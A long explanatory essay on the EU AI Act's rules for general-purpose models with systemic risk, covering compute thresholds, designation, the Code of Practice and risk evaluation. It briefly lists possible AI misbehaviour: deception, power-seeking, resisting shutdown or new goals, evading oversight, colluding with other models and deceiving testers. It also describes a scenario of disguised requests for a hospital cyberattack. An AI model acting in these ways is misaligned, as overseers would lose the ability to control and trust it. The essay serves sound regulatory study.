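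Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision and let it respond. The provider's duties continue in the meantime, and the guidelines set no deadline for the decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. For example, a provider whose arguments succeeded because it forecast weak performance would presumably have to notify again if the finished model performed very well.

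### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results and other evidence of capability, impact on the internal market due to the model's reach, and the number of registered end users. The annex presumes a high impact due to reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. That presumption applies to only one criterion, and the provider has no extra duties unless the Commission designates the model.

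The Commission can separately designate a model if its provider did not notify the Commission as required. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine. In an ordinary designation under Annex XIII, the duties apply only once the provider hears of the decision.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess an Annex XIII designation after six months. The provider must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision, which might include rival models overtaking its own. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

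The Commission gained the power to designate models as carrying systemic risk on 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines. It is unclear whether it has designated any yet. Designation matters little for the leading developers, because models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are treated as carrying systemic risk without it.

#### Measuring reach

In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre released six external studies to inform how the EU applies Chapter V. One covers reach, and the others cover compute, categorisation, modified models, capabilities and safety benchmarks. None represents the Commission's position.

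*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot but not people who only read AI-written articles, because counting those readers would place almost every internet user within the reach of every major model.

The study proposes that companies serving more than a certain number of users report how many people use each model per month. For a website or app, they would count registered users plus the IP addresses of unregistered visitors. For an API, they would count customer accounts, but since one account may belong to an app with a million users, the app's operator would also report its own users. The regulator would add up the figures from different companies, because several may host the same open model. The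 study rejects surveys, because most people don't know which version of a model they are using, and proxies such as downloads. It leaves open whether the Act allows the regulator to demand these reports.

The study is mainly about bias that gradually affects what millions of people believe. Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes, but think these milder harms are almost certainly happening already. They expect a useful threshold to be in the millions of users, whereas Annex XIII refers to 10,000 business users, a number that a popular model could pass long before then. Designating a model because of its reach would also impose duties designed mostly for other dangers. For example, protecting a model's weights from theft does not reduce political bias, although a provider could test for bias as part of its risk assessment.

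### Modified models

A company generally becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the modified one is too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. For the 405-billion-parameter model above, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than it takes to train many models from scratch.

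Companies often do not know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they cannot estimate it either, the guidelines use the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the limit is then a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that modifies the same model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore become a provider only if it could not find out or estimate the original compute.

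The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. It admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third limit. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that many European businesses modify existing models rather than build their own, and that small changes should not burden them unduly.

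That is a reasonable aim, but the rule can leave a model above the threshold with no company required to notify the Commission. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The first company never passed the 10^25 threshold. The second used less than a third of the original compute, so the indicative rule does not make it a provider.

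The amount of compute is also a poor guide to a modification's effect. A short round of fine-tuning intended to remove a model's safeguards could make it much more dangerous with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission could depart from the one-third figure in such a case, because its underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One of the Joint Research Centre's studies instead looks at changes in the model's behaviour.

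### Is compute a good way to pick out risky models?

The best-known case for compute thresholds is that of Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*. It can be broken down into four premises:

1. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.
2. More capable models tend to pose greater risks.
3. A developer can estimate compute early, and outsiders can check the figure.
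4. No other available measure does all this as well.

They conclude that regulators should use compute to identify models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. The AI Act goes a little further by imposing the full set of duties on the provider of any model above the threshold, unless the provider can persuade the Commission otherwise.

Better methods and data let developers get the same capability from less compute, which weakens the link between compute and capability over time. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2024 would take 10^25 in 2026 and 5 × 10^24 in 2027. From 2026 it would no longer exceed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, though it would be just as capable of helping someone make a pathogen, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

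There are equally good reasons to raise the threshold. High-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models, but as the leading developers use more compute, 10^25 FLOP covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier. The AI Office also has limited staff, so supervising more models leaves less time for each. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on whether it is meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger or the most advanced models of the day. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", which supports the second reading.

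The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that the law empowers it to adopt and that the European Parliament or the Council can block. It can also use this power to add benchmarks and other indicators. Holistic AI's copy of the text still has the original figure of 10^25.

Training compute is an imprecise measure of what a model can do because it excludes the compute the model uses when answering. Many recent models do better when they have more time to reason before they answer, so two models with the same training compute can differ considerably in capability. The gap is narrower because the training that teaches a model to reason does count. The measure still has some use, since a weak model is unlikely to become a frontier model just by reasoning for longer.

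**Distillation.** I take this to be the most serious problem.

 

If a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens generated by a model with 405 billion, generating the tokens takes about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP and training on them takes about 4.8 × 10^22. The small model's total is therefore less than a tenth of the threshold, because the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model do not count. If they did, every small model trained on a large model's output would be treated as carrying systemic risk, including many weak ones. The exception is therefore sensible for most models, but it also leaves out a small model that has acquired a dangerous capability from a larger one.

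CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues more broadly that thresholds based on a single measure depart from the Act's original approach of regulating AI without favouring or penalising particular technologies.

Compute still seems a reasonable first filter, because the law can correct mistakes in both directions. A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Providers have the evidence and a strong reason to contest a wrong presumption, but little reason to come forward about a model that the threshold misses, so the Commission has to find those models itself. Missed models are therefore the bigger weakness, and the Commission needs some way to measure capabilities directly.

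### An index of capabilities

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a single score that summarises a model's benchmark results. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so one number can capture much of the difference between them. The researchers calculate it using principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model.

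The example uses more than 30 models and four public benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (questions on many subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (hard mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). A model's score is 5.25 less than the weighted sum of its four results, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. The weights are 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval.

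A model that got 70%, 50%, 55% and 90% on the four tests would score about 1.25. The regulator then picks a reference model to set the cut-off. The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example, which gives a cut-off of 0.99, so the model scoring 1.25 would count as having high-impact capabilities.

Weaker models would not need every test, which would save money. A score below 65% on MMLU-Pro would rule a model out immediately, and low scores on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 would rule out others. Only the remaining models would be given the more expensive tests, which could include longer programming tasks.

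A company might deliberately make its model do badly on benchmarks to avoid the extra duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues think the damage to its reputation would discourage this, since developers use the same benchmarks to advertise their models. They also suggest that if the regulator gets a substantially better score with the same methods, the regulator's result should prevail.

The index captures gains from better data and from distillation, which compute misses, but it doesn't establish where the cut-off should be. GPT-4o, released in 2024, would be far too low a reference for the most advanced models of late 2026. Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. HumanEval may already have stopped separating the best models by 2025, according to the study, which therefore recommends updating the tests and the cut-off every six months. The index's general score also doesn't measure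 danger, because a model could be mediocre at mathematics and programming but unusually good at biology.

### ESM3, a model that designs proteins

ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, is such a specialised model. A user supplies part of the information about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and function, and the model fills in the rest, which helps scientists design new proteins. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, worry that it could also help someone develop a biological weapon. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that this assessment is subjective and not based on measurements, and other researchers doubt that today's biological models add much to the danger.

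ESM3 was trained with too little compute to be treated as carrying systemic risk on that basis. Qureshi and colleagues report 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which anyone can download. That is about a tenth of the threshold, and it is probably too high for this version. With their figure of 771 billion training tokens, the 6ND rule (6 × parameters × training tokens) gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, below even the 10^23 FLOP in the indicative test for GPAI models. The reported figure more likely belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters.

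Both routes in Article 51, including designation, apply only to general-purpose models, however dangerous a specialised one may be. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs, but this helps the case for designating ESM3 only if ESM3 is general-purpose. ESM3 performs several distinct tasks, all involving proteins, and the Act does not specify whether generality within one field is enough. The billion-parameter figure in the Act's preamble supports including ESM3. The Commission's indicative test counts against it, because ESM3 generates neither human language nor images or video. The guidelines also give a model built for physical systems as an example of one that is not general-purpose.

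*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a Joint Research Centre study, would probably not help ESM3's critics either. It proposes testing generality in four areas: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. It sets no pass mark and leaves open how to combine the results. The method of combining them matters when a model's scores are uneven. A model that scored 0.9 in three areas and 0.1 in the fourth would have an ordinary average of 0.70, but a harmonic mean, which penalises low scores, of 0.30.

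Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. The quickest remedy they propose is for the Commission to interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and then designate the model, preferably while also revising its guidelines. The guidelines leave some room for this because they allow for exceptional models that fail the indicative test but are still general-purpose. EvolutionaryScale could reply that a model that handles only proteins is not general-purpose, and that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences because a broad model may handle them alongside text. This reply is strong enough that a court might well accept it.

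Amending the Act to let the Commission designate dangerous specialised models directly would be slower but safer. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest adding biological models to the EU's list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses and need a licence for export. Listing these models would not stop someone inside the EU from misusing them, and export controls can do little about models people have already downloaded.

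## How providers identify systemic risks

Article 55 tells providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but gives no procedure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supplies one, which signatories carry out as a cycle of four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks that could stem from the model.
2. Analyse each one, which includes testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
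3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again at step 1.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers repeat the cycle until every identified risk is acceptable. A risk that a provider overlooks or dismisses at step 1 never reaches the other steps, which is why much of the argument over the Code has been about identification.

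### When a full cycle is needed

A signatory must complete a full cycle before it places a model on the market. It must run another whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. These grounds can include new abilities the model has gained through further training or tools, a new way people are using it, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, or a better test that casts doubt on old results. If the signatory itself makes the change, such as by letting a chatbot's model control the user's computer, it must finish the cycle before releasing the change.

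A signatory's most capable models also need a new cycle at least every six months. A model is exempt if nothing relevant about it has changed, if another model will replace it as the most capable within a month, or if it is no riskier than a model that already counts as safe. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) dropped a fixed six-month rule to avoid unnecessary work, but the final text restores it for the most capable models.

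Between full cycles, signatories run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or before more people get access. The third draft suggested testing at every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute, but the final Code lets each signatory set the interval. A worrying result can lead to a full cycle. Signatories can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still valid.

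### Compiling the list

Identification, which is Commitment 2 of the chapter, starts with a list of risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic. Appendix 1.1 sorts risks into five types, taken from Article 3(65), by what they threaten: fundamental rights, safety, public health, public security or society as a whole. It also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile the list:

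- major accidents, and harm to critical sectors or infrastructure
- harm to public mental health, the environment or animals
- harm to free expression, non-discrimination or privacy
- harm to economic security or democratic processes, and concentration of power
- illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent

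To identify systemic risks, the provider must take account of general sources, such as research papers, incident databases and interviews with experts or members of the public. It must also use what it knows about its own model and similar ones, along with any relevant information from the AI Office, the scientific panel or other initiatives that the AI Office endorses for this purpose. For example, if a rival publishes details of a near miss with a similar model, the provider should consider whether the same could happen with its own.

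### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

The provider then examines the nature of each risk, using the characteristics described earlier, such as speed and reversibility. It also examines the risk's sources. The Code defines a source as a factor that, alone or combined with others, might give rise to systemic risk, and divides sources into three groups.

A **capability** is something the model can do. The Code does not define the word, but Appendix 1.3 lists 14 capabilities, including offensive hacking, long-term planning, evading human oversight and automating AI research. A **propensity** is a tendency to behave in a certain way. The appendix lists ten, including discriminatory bias, making things up and "colluding" with other AI models. **Affordances** are what the model's configuration and surroundings make possible, such as access to tools. The appendix lists 13 affordances and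 other contextual factors, including the number of users, how easily someone could remove the safeguards and how well potential victims can defend themselves.

For example, the ability to write a convincing fake news story is a capability. A tendency to invent facts when nobody has asked for fiction is a propensity. Access to a social media account, which would let the model publish the story itself, is an affordance.

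None of these is a risk in itself. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) noted that many of the listed capabilities are also important for beneficial uses. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker praised the final lists as "pretty state-of-the-art". The lists are thorough, but they don't specify how much weight a provider should give each source.

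The provider must then decide which of the listed risks are systemic by applying the three parts of the definition in Article 3(65). The Code adds no scoring method, so two careful companies could reach different answers.

Bias could qualify as a systemic risk, even though the Code lists it as a propensity and the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact *capabilities*. Loss of control also depends partly on propensities, such as power-seeking, and every signatory has to assess it. It makes more sense to ask whether advanced capabilities make a tendency more dangerous than to exclude every propensity. The Code's final list of capabilities also has an entry, absent from the second draft, for those that could cause serious and persistent breaches of fundamental rights.

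### The four specified risks

The provider then adds the four specified risks, which Appendix 1.4 defines. It must include each one even if the model seems harmless in that respect, though its analysis may later show that the risk is low.

| Specified risk | Definition | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents of these kinds | Significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing their potential impact, at any stage from designing and acquiring weapons or materials to releasing them |
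| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Risks that may come from deception, power-seeking, resistance to new goals, reasoning about itself, copying or improving itself, building or improving other AI on its own, or aims and values that differ from those of humans |
| Cyber offence | Enabling sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including on critical systems | Significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing their potential impact, for instance by automating the search for software flaws |
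| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, in large populations or among high-stakes decision-makers | Significantly stronger abilities of this kind, particularly over long conversations and where people do not know about the influence or cannot reasonably detect it |

The definitions exclude much ordinary harm. A single phishing email, for example, is not a large-scale, sophisticated cyberattack, however well a model wrote it. Manipulation does not need a mass audience, though, since misleading one minister during a crisis could be enough. The third draft expressly included large-scale fraud under manipulation, but the final text does not, so a provider worried about such fraud may have to add it to its own list of risks.

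### Scenarios

For each identified risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how it might materialise. The final Code requires only that their number and level of detail be "appropriate". The third draft, which is still a good template, required at least one scenario for each risk, covering foreseeable uses and misuses. Each scenario had to set out the sources of the risk and the "pathways to harm", meaning the chain of events that leads to the damage.

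The choice of scenario affects later tests because testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario. If the scenario includes only a lone amateur, this requirement is easy to meet. The Code also requires state-of-the-art testing techniques, which limits how much a provider can gain by imagining weak attackers.

### An example: a strong coding model

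Suppose a company is about to release a model that can write software better than its rivals, work alone for hours and run commands on a computer. The company reads the research on AI and hacking, looks at incidents involving its previous model and interviews security experts. Its list might include the four risks below, shown with one reasonable set of answers.

| Possible risk | Type | Main sources | Systemic? |
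|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use the model to disable hospitals | Public health, public security | Hacking ability, autonomy, tool use | Yes, and the company must assess cyber offence anyway |
| The model damages a factory's control system while working unsupervised | Safety | Autonomy, unreliability, access to physical systems | Yes, if the accident could be large and older models could not have done the job alone |
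| The model puts the same security flaw into thousands of products | Safety, society as a whole | Unreliability, number of users | Perhaps, if people trust the model so much that they stop checking its code |
| The model writes recruitment software that ranks some ethnic groups lower | Fundamental rights | Discriminatory bias, number of users | Doubtful, unless advanced capabilities make the bias worse or harder to notice |

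The company then adds the other three specified risks. Loss of control deserves particular attention because a model that programs well may also be able to improve AI systems. The company must also analyse manipulation, even though it looks less relevant to a coding tool.

For cyber offence, a written scenario might read like this:

> Five criminals with ordinary programming skills use stolen accounts to access the model and disguise their requests as routine security testing. The model finds a previously unknown flaw in a remote-access program that many European hospitals use, and writes code to exploit it. Over one weekend, copies of the model attack 200 hospitals and adapt to each network without human help. The group locks the patient records and demands payment. For ten days, hospitals cancel operations and divert ambulances, and some patients die.

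The longer version is much more useful than "A malicious actor uses the model for a cyberattack." With it, testers can measure whether the model can find unknown flaws in this kind of software, whether it can adapt to an unfamiliar network, and how often it refuses disguised requests. The company can also compare the damage in the scenario with what the same five people could have done using last year's model.

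The company could write a second scenario about stronger attackers. It could borrow the description in the Code's glossary of a group comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, working for several months with up to €1 million. That description was written for the separate problem of protecting models against outside attackers. The second scenario would cover how much faster the model makes people who already have expertise, whereas the first covers whether it can replace missing expertise.

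### How the mandatory list changed

The drafters cut the list of mandatory risks from six to four. The table's publication dates come from CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* for the first draft and from the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) for the second and third.

| Version | Mandatory risks | Discrimination | Major accidents |
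|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | 6 | Mandatory | Optional |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | 5 | Mandatory if large-scale and illegal | Signatories must consider them |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | 4 | For "potential consideration" | For "potential consideration" |
| Final Code, 10 July 2025 | 4 | Signatories must consider it | Signatories must consider them |

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) listed cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination as systemic risks. The second draft shortened the list by moving automated AI research under loss of control, which was mostly a reorganisation. The third draft made a change of policy by removing large-scale discrimination.

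The definition of manipulation also became narrower. The first draft's definition covered loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", which is close to the slow harm to public debate discussed earlier. The final definition requires strategic distortion.

Critics of the third draft were right that discrimination had been removed from the mandatory list. Major accidents and privacy were never on it, so there was no earlier duty to assess every model for major accidents. Child sexual abuse material and intimate images were an open question in the first draft, and signatories were told to consider them in the second.

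### The dispute over fundamental rights

The digital rights group CDT (2024) had already complained that the first draft favoured theoretical safety risks over rights violations for which there was evidence. After the third draft, many others also objected. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* called the list of optional risks "shockingly broad". In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other groups wrote that the draft replaced a duty to investigate risks with a choice of which ones to investigate.

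A provider has a reason to identify few risks, because each additional one means more testing and paperwork. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) adds that outside testers could not correct an omission, since they had to examine only the risks the provider had identified. That limit remains in the final Code.

The drafters' main reply, in the third draft, was that some of the removed risks were serious but "better addressed" by other law. They named the AI Act's rules for AI systems, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies.

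CDT finds gaps in each of these laws. The Digital Services Act's risk assessments apply only to the biggest platforms and search engines, and the Digital Markets Act requires no assessment of fundamental rights. Data protection law can apply to models, but regulators decide case by case. The AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems put the duty on the company that builds the product, which may be unable to fix the underlying model. A small firm selling a recruitment tool can test for bias, change its instructions to the model or switch models, but it usually cannot retrain a frontier model that marks people down for their dialect.

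This seems to me the critics' best point, and the later delay to the high-risk rules makes it stronger for now. 

The 2026 ban on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent closes one of the gaps.

The drafting history gives little support to another possible reply, that nobody can yet measure these risks well enough. One consideration in the second draft was whether methods for assessing a risk at the provider's level existed or "can reasonably be developed", and that draft still put discrimination on the mandatory list. Immature methods would also be an odd reason to leave out discrimination while keeping loss of control. The final Code endorses the precautionary principle for risks that the available science cannot yet fully assess, so weak methods alone do not justify ignoring a risk.

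The drafters also made the legal argument that the list should focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, as Article 3(65) requires. CDT would look instead at the scale of a model's impact, and *Civil society's urgent warning* cites a letter in which negotiators of the Act rejected the narrow reading. The drafters' argument is stronger, because the word "specific" is in the definition and a later letter cannot remove it. But discrimination could still qualify under their reading, since some kinds of bias seem to grow with model size. CDT points to research in which larger models understood African American English better yet could be more prejudiced against its speakers.

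The final wording is a compromise. Signatories must draw on discrimination, privacy, major accidents and the other examples when they compile their list, whereas under the third draft they could skip these. They can still conclude that a particular risk is not systemic. If they find that it is, they have more freedom to set the standard for accepting it than they have with the four specified risks.

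A signatory must describe its identification process to the AI Office in its report on the model, and keep a record of its key decisions, which the office can ask to see. The Code does not expressly require a reason for every rejected risk, so the office could miss a weak argument for rejecting one if the description is brief and it doesn't ask for more. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework based mainly on the Code and written for a developer concerned with "potential catastrophic risks". A company that copied this template's focus could easily give discrimination little attention.

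A provider that leaves a risk off its list must still report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It must also take those incidents into account when it next compiles the list. If its model turns out to have discriminated illegally against thousands of job applicants, the provider will find it much harder to leave discrimination out again.

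## How systemic risks are measured, and by whom

Once a provider has identified a risk and written scenarios for it, it still has to find out how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Commitment 3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers this work. For every risk on its list, a signatory must:

1. gather information about the risk from sources other than the model
2. evaluate the model
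3. model how the harm could come about
4. estimate the probability and severity of the harm
5. monitor the model after release

The tasks overlap, and the provider may need to return to one after seeing the results of another. In the earlier scenario, where five criminals use a coding model to attack 200 hospitals, the provider could look up how often criminals attack hospitals, how long hospitals take to recover and what rival models can already do before testing anything. The Code suggests gathering such model-independent information through literature reviews, incident databases, market analyses, forecasts, and interviews with experts or people the model might affect. It also suggests reviewing the training data for signs of tampering, although that data is not really independent of the model.

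The company has to use this information when it designs the tests. If it learns that many hospitals run old software, for instance, the tests should include old software.

The Code lets the provider choose its tests, as long as the method suits the model and the risk. A provider can use sets of questions, practical tasks, simulations or adversarial testing (red-teaming). It can run a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. It can also study "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately given a dangerous trait. It must include some open-ended testing, because a fixed test finds only the behaviour its designers thought of.

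### What Appendix 3 requires of an evaluation

Appendix 3 sets the standard for evaluations in a full assessment cycle. The lighter tests between cycles do not have to meet it.

Evaluations must have internal validity (the result is correct for the conditions of the test), external validity (the result holds in real use) and reproducibility (other people repeating the test get the same result). A hacking test with a programming error in its scoring lacks internal validity. An error-free test on a simplified network may still lack external validity if real hospital networks are very different.

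The appendix does not mention statistical uncertainty, which can be large. If a model completes 12 of 40 hacking tasks, its score is 30%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 44%. Another model that scored 40% on the same test might be no better. An international network of government AI institutes has agreed on some principles for reporting evaluations, in which it calls uncertainty estimates critical to statistical validity. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published these principles.

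Testers must also bring out the model's full ability, which the Code calls elicitation. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers gave it too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions. The Code requires state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk of underestimating the model through poor testing, and the risk that the model deceives its testers. Testers must match both the skill of the attackers in the scenario and the way people will use the model. If the company plans to sell its coding model with access to a computer's command line, it must test it with that access. The same applies if the company knows that customers already use similar models that way and cannot rule out the same use of its own.

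If the case for releasing a model depends on safeguards, the provider must also test the safeguards, including under deliberate attack. The amount of testing depends on how much the provider relies on them. A company that says its model could help make a pathogen but will always refuse to do so needs much stronger evidence about the refusals than a company whose model lacks the ability.

The testing team needs technical skill and knowledge of the subject. The Code lists a PhD, three years of relevant work or the design of a widely used evaluation as signs of this expertise. The team must have adequate access to the model, which can include its internal activity, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. The team also needs enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers who can find bugs or refusals that artificially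 lower the scores.

Testers also need enough time. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. This is only an example, but a company that gave its testers three days would find that hard to justify.

### From test results to an estimate

Risk modelling connects the test results to the harm in the scenario. The Code requires state-of-the-art methods without naming any. A simple method is to divide the scenario into steps and estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened.

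Suppose the company estimates a 30% chance that a criminal group tries such an attack with its model in a given year, a 20% chance that the model finds a usable flaw, and a 50% chance that the attack then spreads to most of the hospitals. The overall probability is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 3%. With lower figures of 20% and 10% for the first two steps, it is 1%. The estimate for the first step comes mostly from crime data, and the other two come mostly from evaluations. If last year's model would have found a flaw only 2% of the time, the 3% estimate would fall to 0.3% for that model, so most of the risk would be new.

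The company also has to estimate the severity. If each of the 200 hospitals lost between €1 million and €3 million, the total damage would be €200 million to €600 million. The Code gives three examples of how a provider can express its estimate, and all three work for this scenario.

| Format | Estimate for the hospital attack |
|---|---|
| Qualitative score | High |
| Qualitative matrix | Probability: unlikely; impact: very high |
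| Quantitative matrix | Probability: 1–3% a year; damage: €200–600 million |

A provider can also use another adequate format, such as a probability distribution. The single score is the easiest to read but the least informative, because "high" could describe a likely minor harm or an unlikely disaster. The qualitative matrix shows probability and severity separately but leaves "unlikely" undefined. If one company uses the word for anything below 10% and another for anything below 1%, identical entries could hide a tenfold difference in risk.

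The AI Office can check the arithmetic in the quantitative matrix. In the example, the expected damage is between €2 million and €18 million a year. That range is wide, but a single figure would imply more certainty than the estimate supports. A damage estimate in euros doesn't include patient deaths, so the company would have to count those separately. For loss of control, there are few past incidents to learn from, so a precise percentage might be little more than a guess, and a well-argued qualitative estimate could be better.

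### Monitoring after release

Providers monitor a model while people are using it to check whether their risk estimate still holds. The Code's examples include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Providers can also analyse logs in ways that protect privacy. A provider whose own product runs on the model must also monitor the model inside that product.

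A company that offers its model through its own service can see much of this directly. One that publishes the weights cannot see how people use their copies, so it has to rely more on incident reports, public forums and outside researchers. The Code accepts these sources, although they are less informative than direct observation.

Signatories must also use their best efforts to collect information for forecasting when their models will reach a higher level of risk. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that such forecasts were a main topic at the third meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, which brings together the Code's signatories and the Commission. Participants also discussed harmful manipulation, for which good tests are scarce.

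### What safety benchmarks can measure

Vanschoren (2025) reports the scarcity of tests as a main finding in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, one of the external studies for the Joint Research Centre. Unlike a capability benchmark, a safety benchmark tests for a particular danger, such as a tendency to give harmful answers. Vanschoren reviewed existing benchmarks but did not test any models. He worked from the Code's third draft, which had the same four specified risks as the final version.

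| Specified risk | State of testing in 2025, according to Vanschoren | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Quite mature | Meta's CyberSecEval, which uses industry standards for software weaknesses and attacks |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Several efforts under way | Tests of whether a model could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons |
| Harmful manipulation | Early | OpenAI's make-me-pay, in which one AI tries to persuade another to transfer money |
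| Loss of control | Early | METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI agent completes half the time |

The last two examples only indirectly measure the risks they are meant to measure. A model that talks another model into giving it money may be persuasive, but the result doesn't show that it could mislead voters. METR's time horizon measures how much work an agent can do alone, not whether it would resist being shut down. Both could be useful partial evidence.

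Vanschoren cites a survey that found 144 safety evaluations, but many cover very narrow topics or use model-written questions, which can be unreliable. He also notes that harmful content, such as biased answers, is more prominent in traditional AI safety benchmarks than in the Code. Many models failed more than 10% of the time on AI Luminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons that covers 12 hazards. MLCommons keeps some of the questions private so that developers cannot prepare for them.

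Benchmarks also go out of date. METR found that AI models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Vanschoren suggests that authorities update safety benchmarks every six months, as Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for capability benchmarks. At the rate METR measured, the time horizon would grow by about 80% between updates.

Vanschoren recommends testing in two tiers to limit the cost. All GPAI models would first take cheap tests of general ability, manipulation and loss of control. Only those that exceeded a capability threshold, showed warning signs or were meant for sensitive fields such as medical diagnosis would take the expensive tests for particular risks. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts. But Article 55 requires evaluations only for models with systemic risk, so the EU would need another legal basis for making every GPAI provider run the first tier.

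He also proposes a "dual trigger" for classifying models, which would combine general capabilities with harmful tendencies. It isn't clear whether a model would have to meet both conditions. If so, a frontier model that did well on today's immature safety tests would avoid the extra duties. If either were enough, the rules would cover weaker models with dangerous tendencies, which is closer to Vanschoren's argument but harder to fit into Article 51. For now, safety benchmarks seem more useful for assessing models that the law already covers.

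His other recommendations are easier to accept. He wants public money and other incentives for better benchmarks, standard procedures for running them, and a group of experts from several fields to add new tests and retire old ones. Shared testing infrastructure would reduce the cost for smaller companies.

### GovAI on biological risk

Even where tests exist, companies may run and report them so differently that nobody can compare the results. This is the first of three problems that *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* identifies. Specialists in AI safety, governance and biosecurity published the paper in October 2026 with GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

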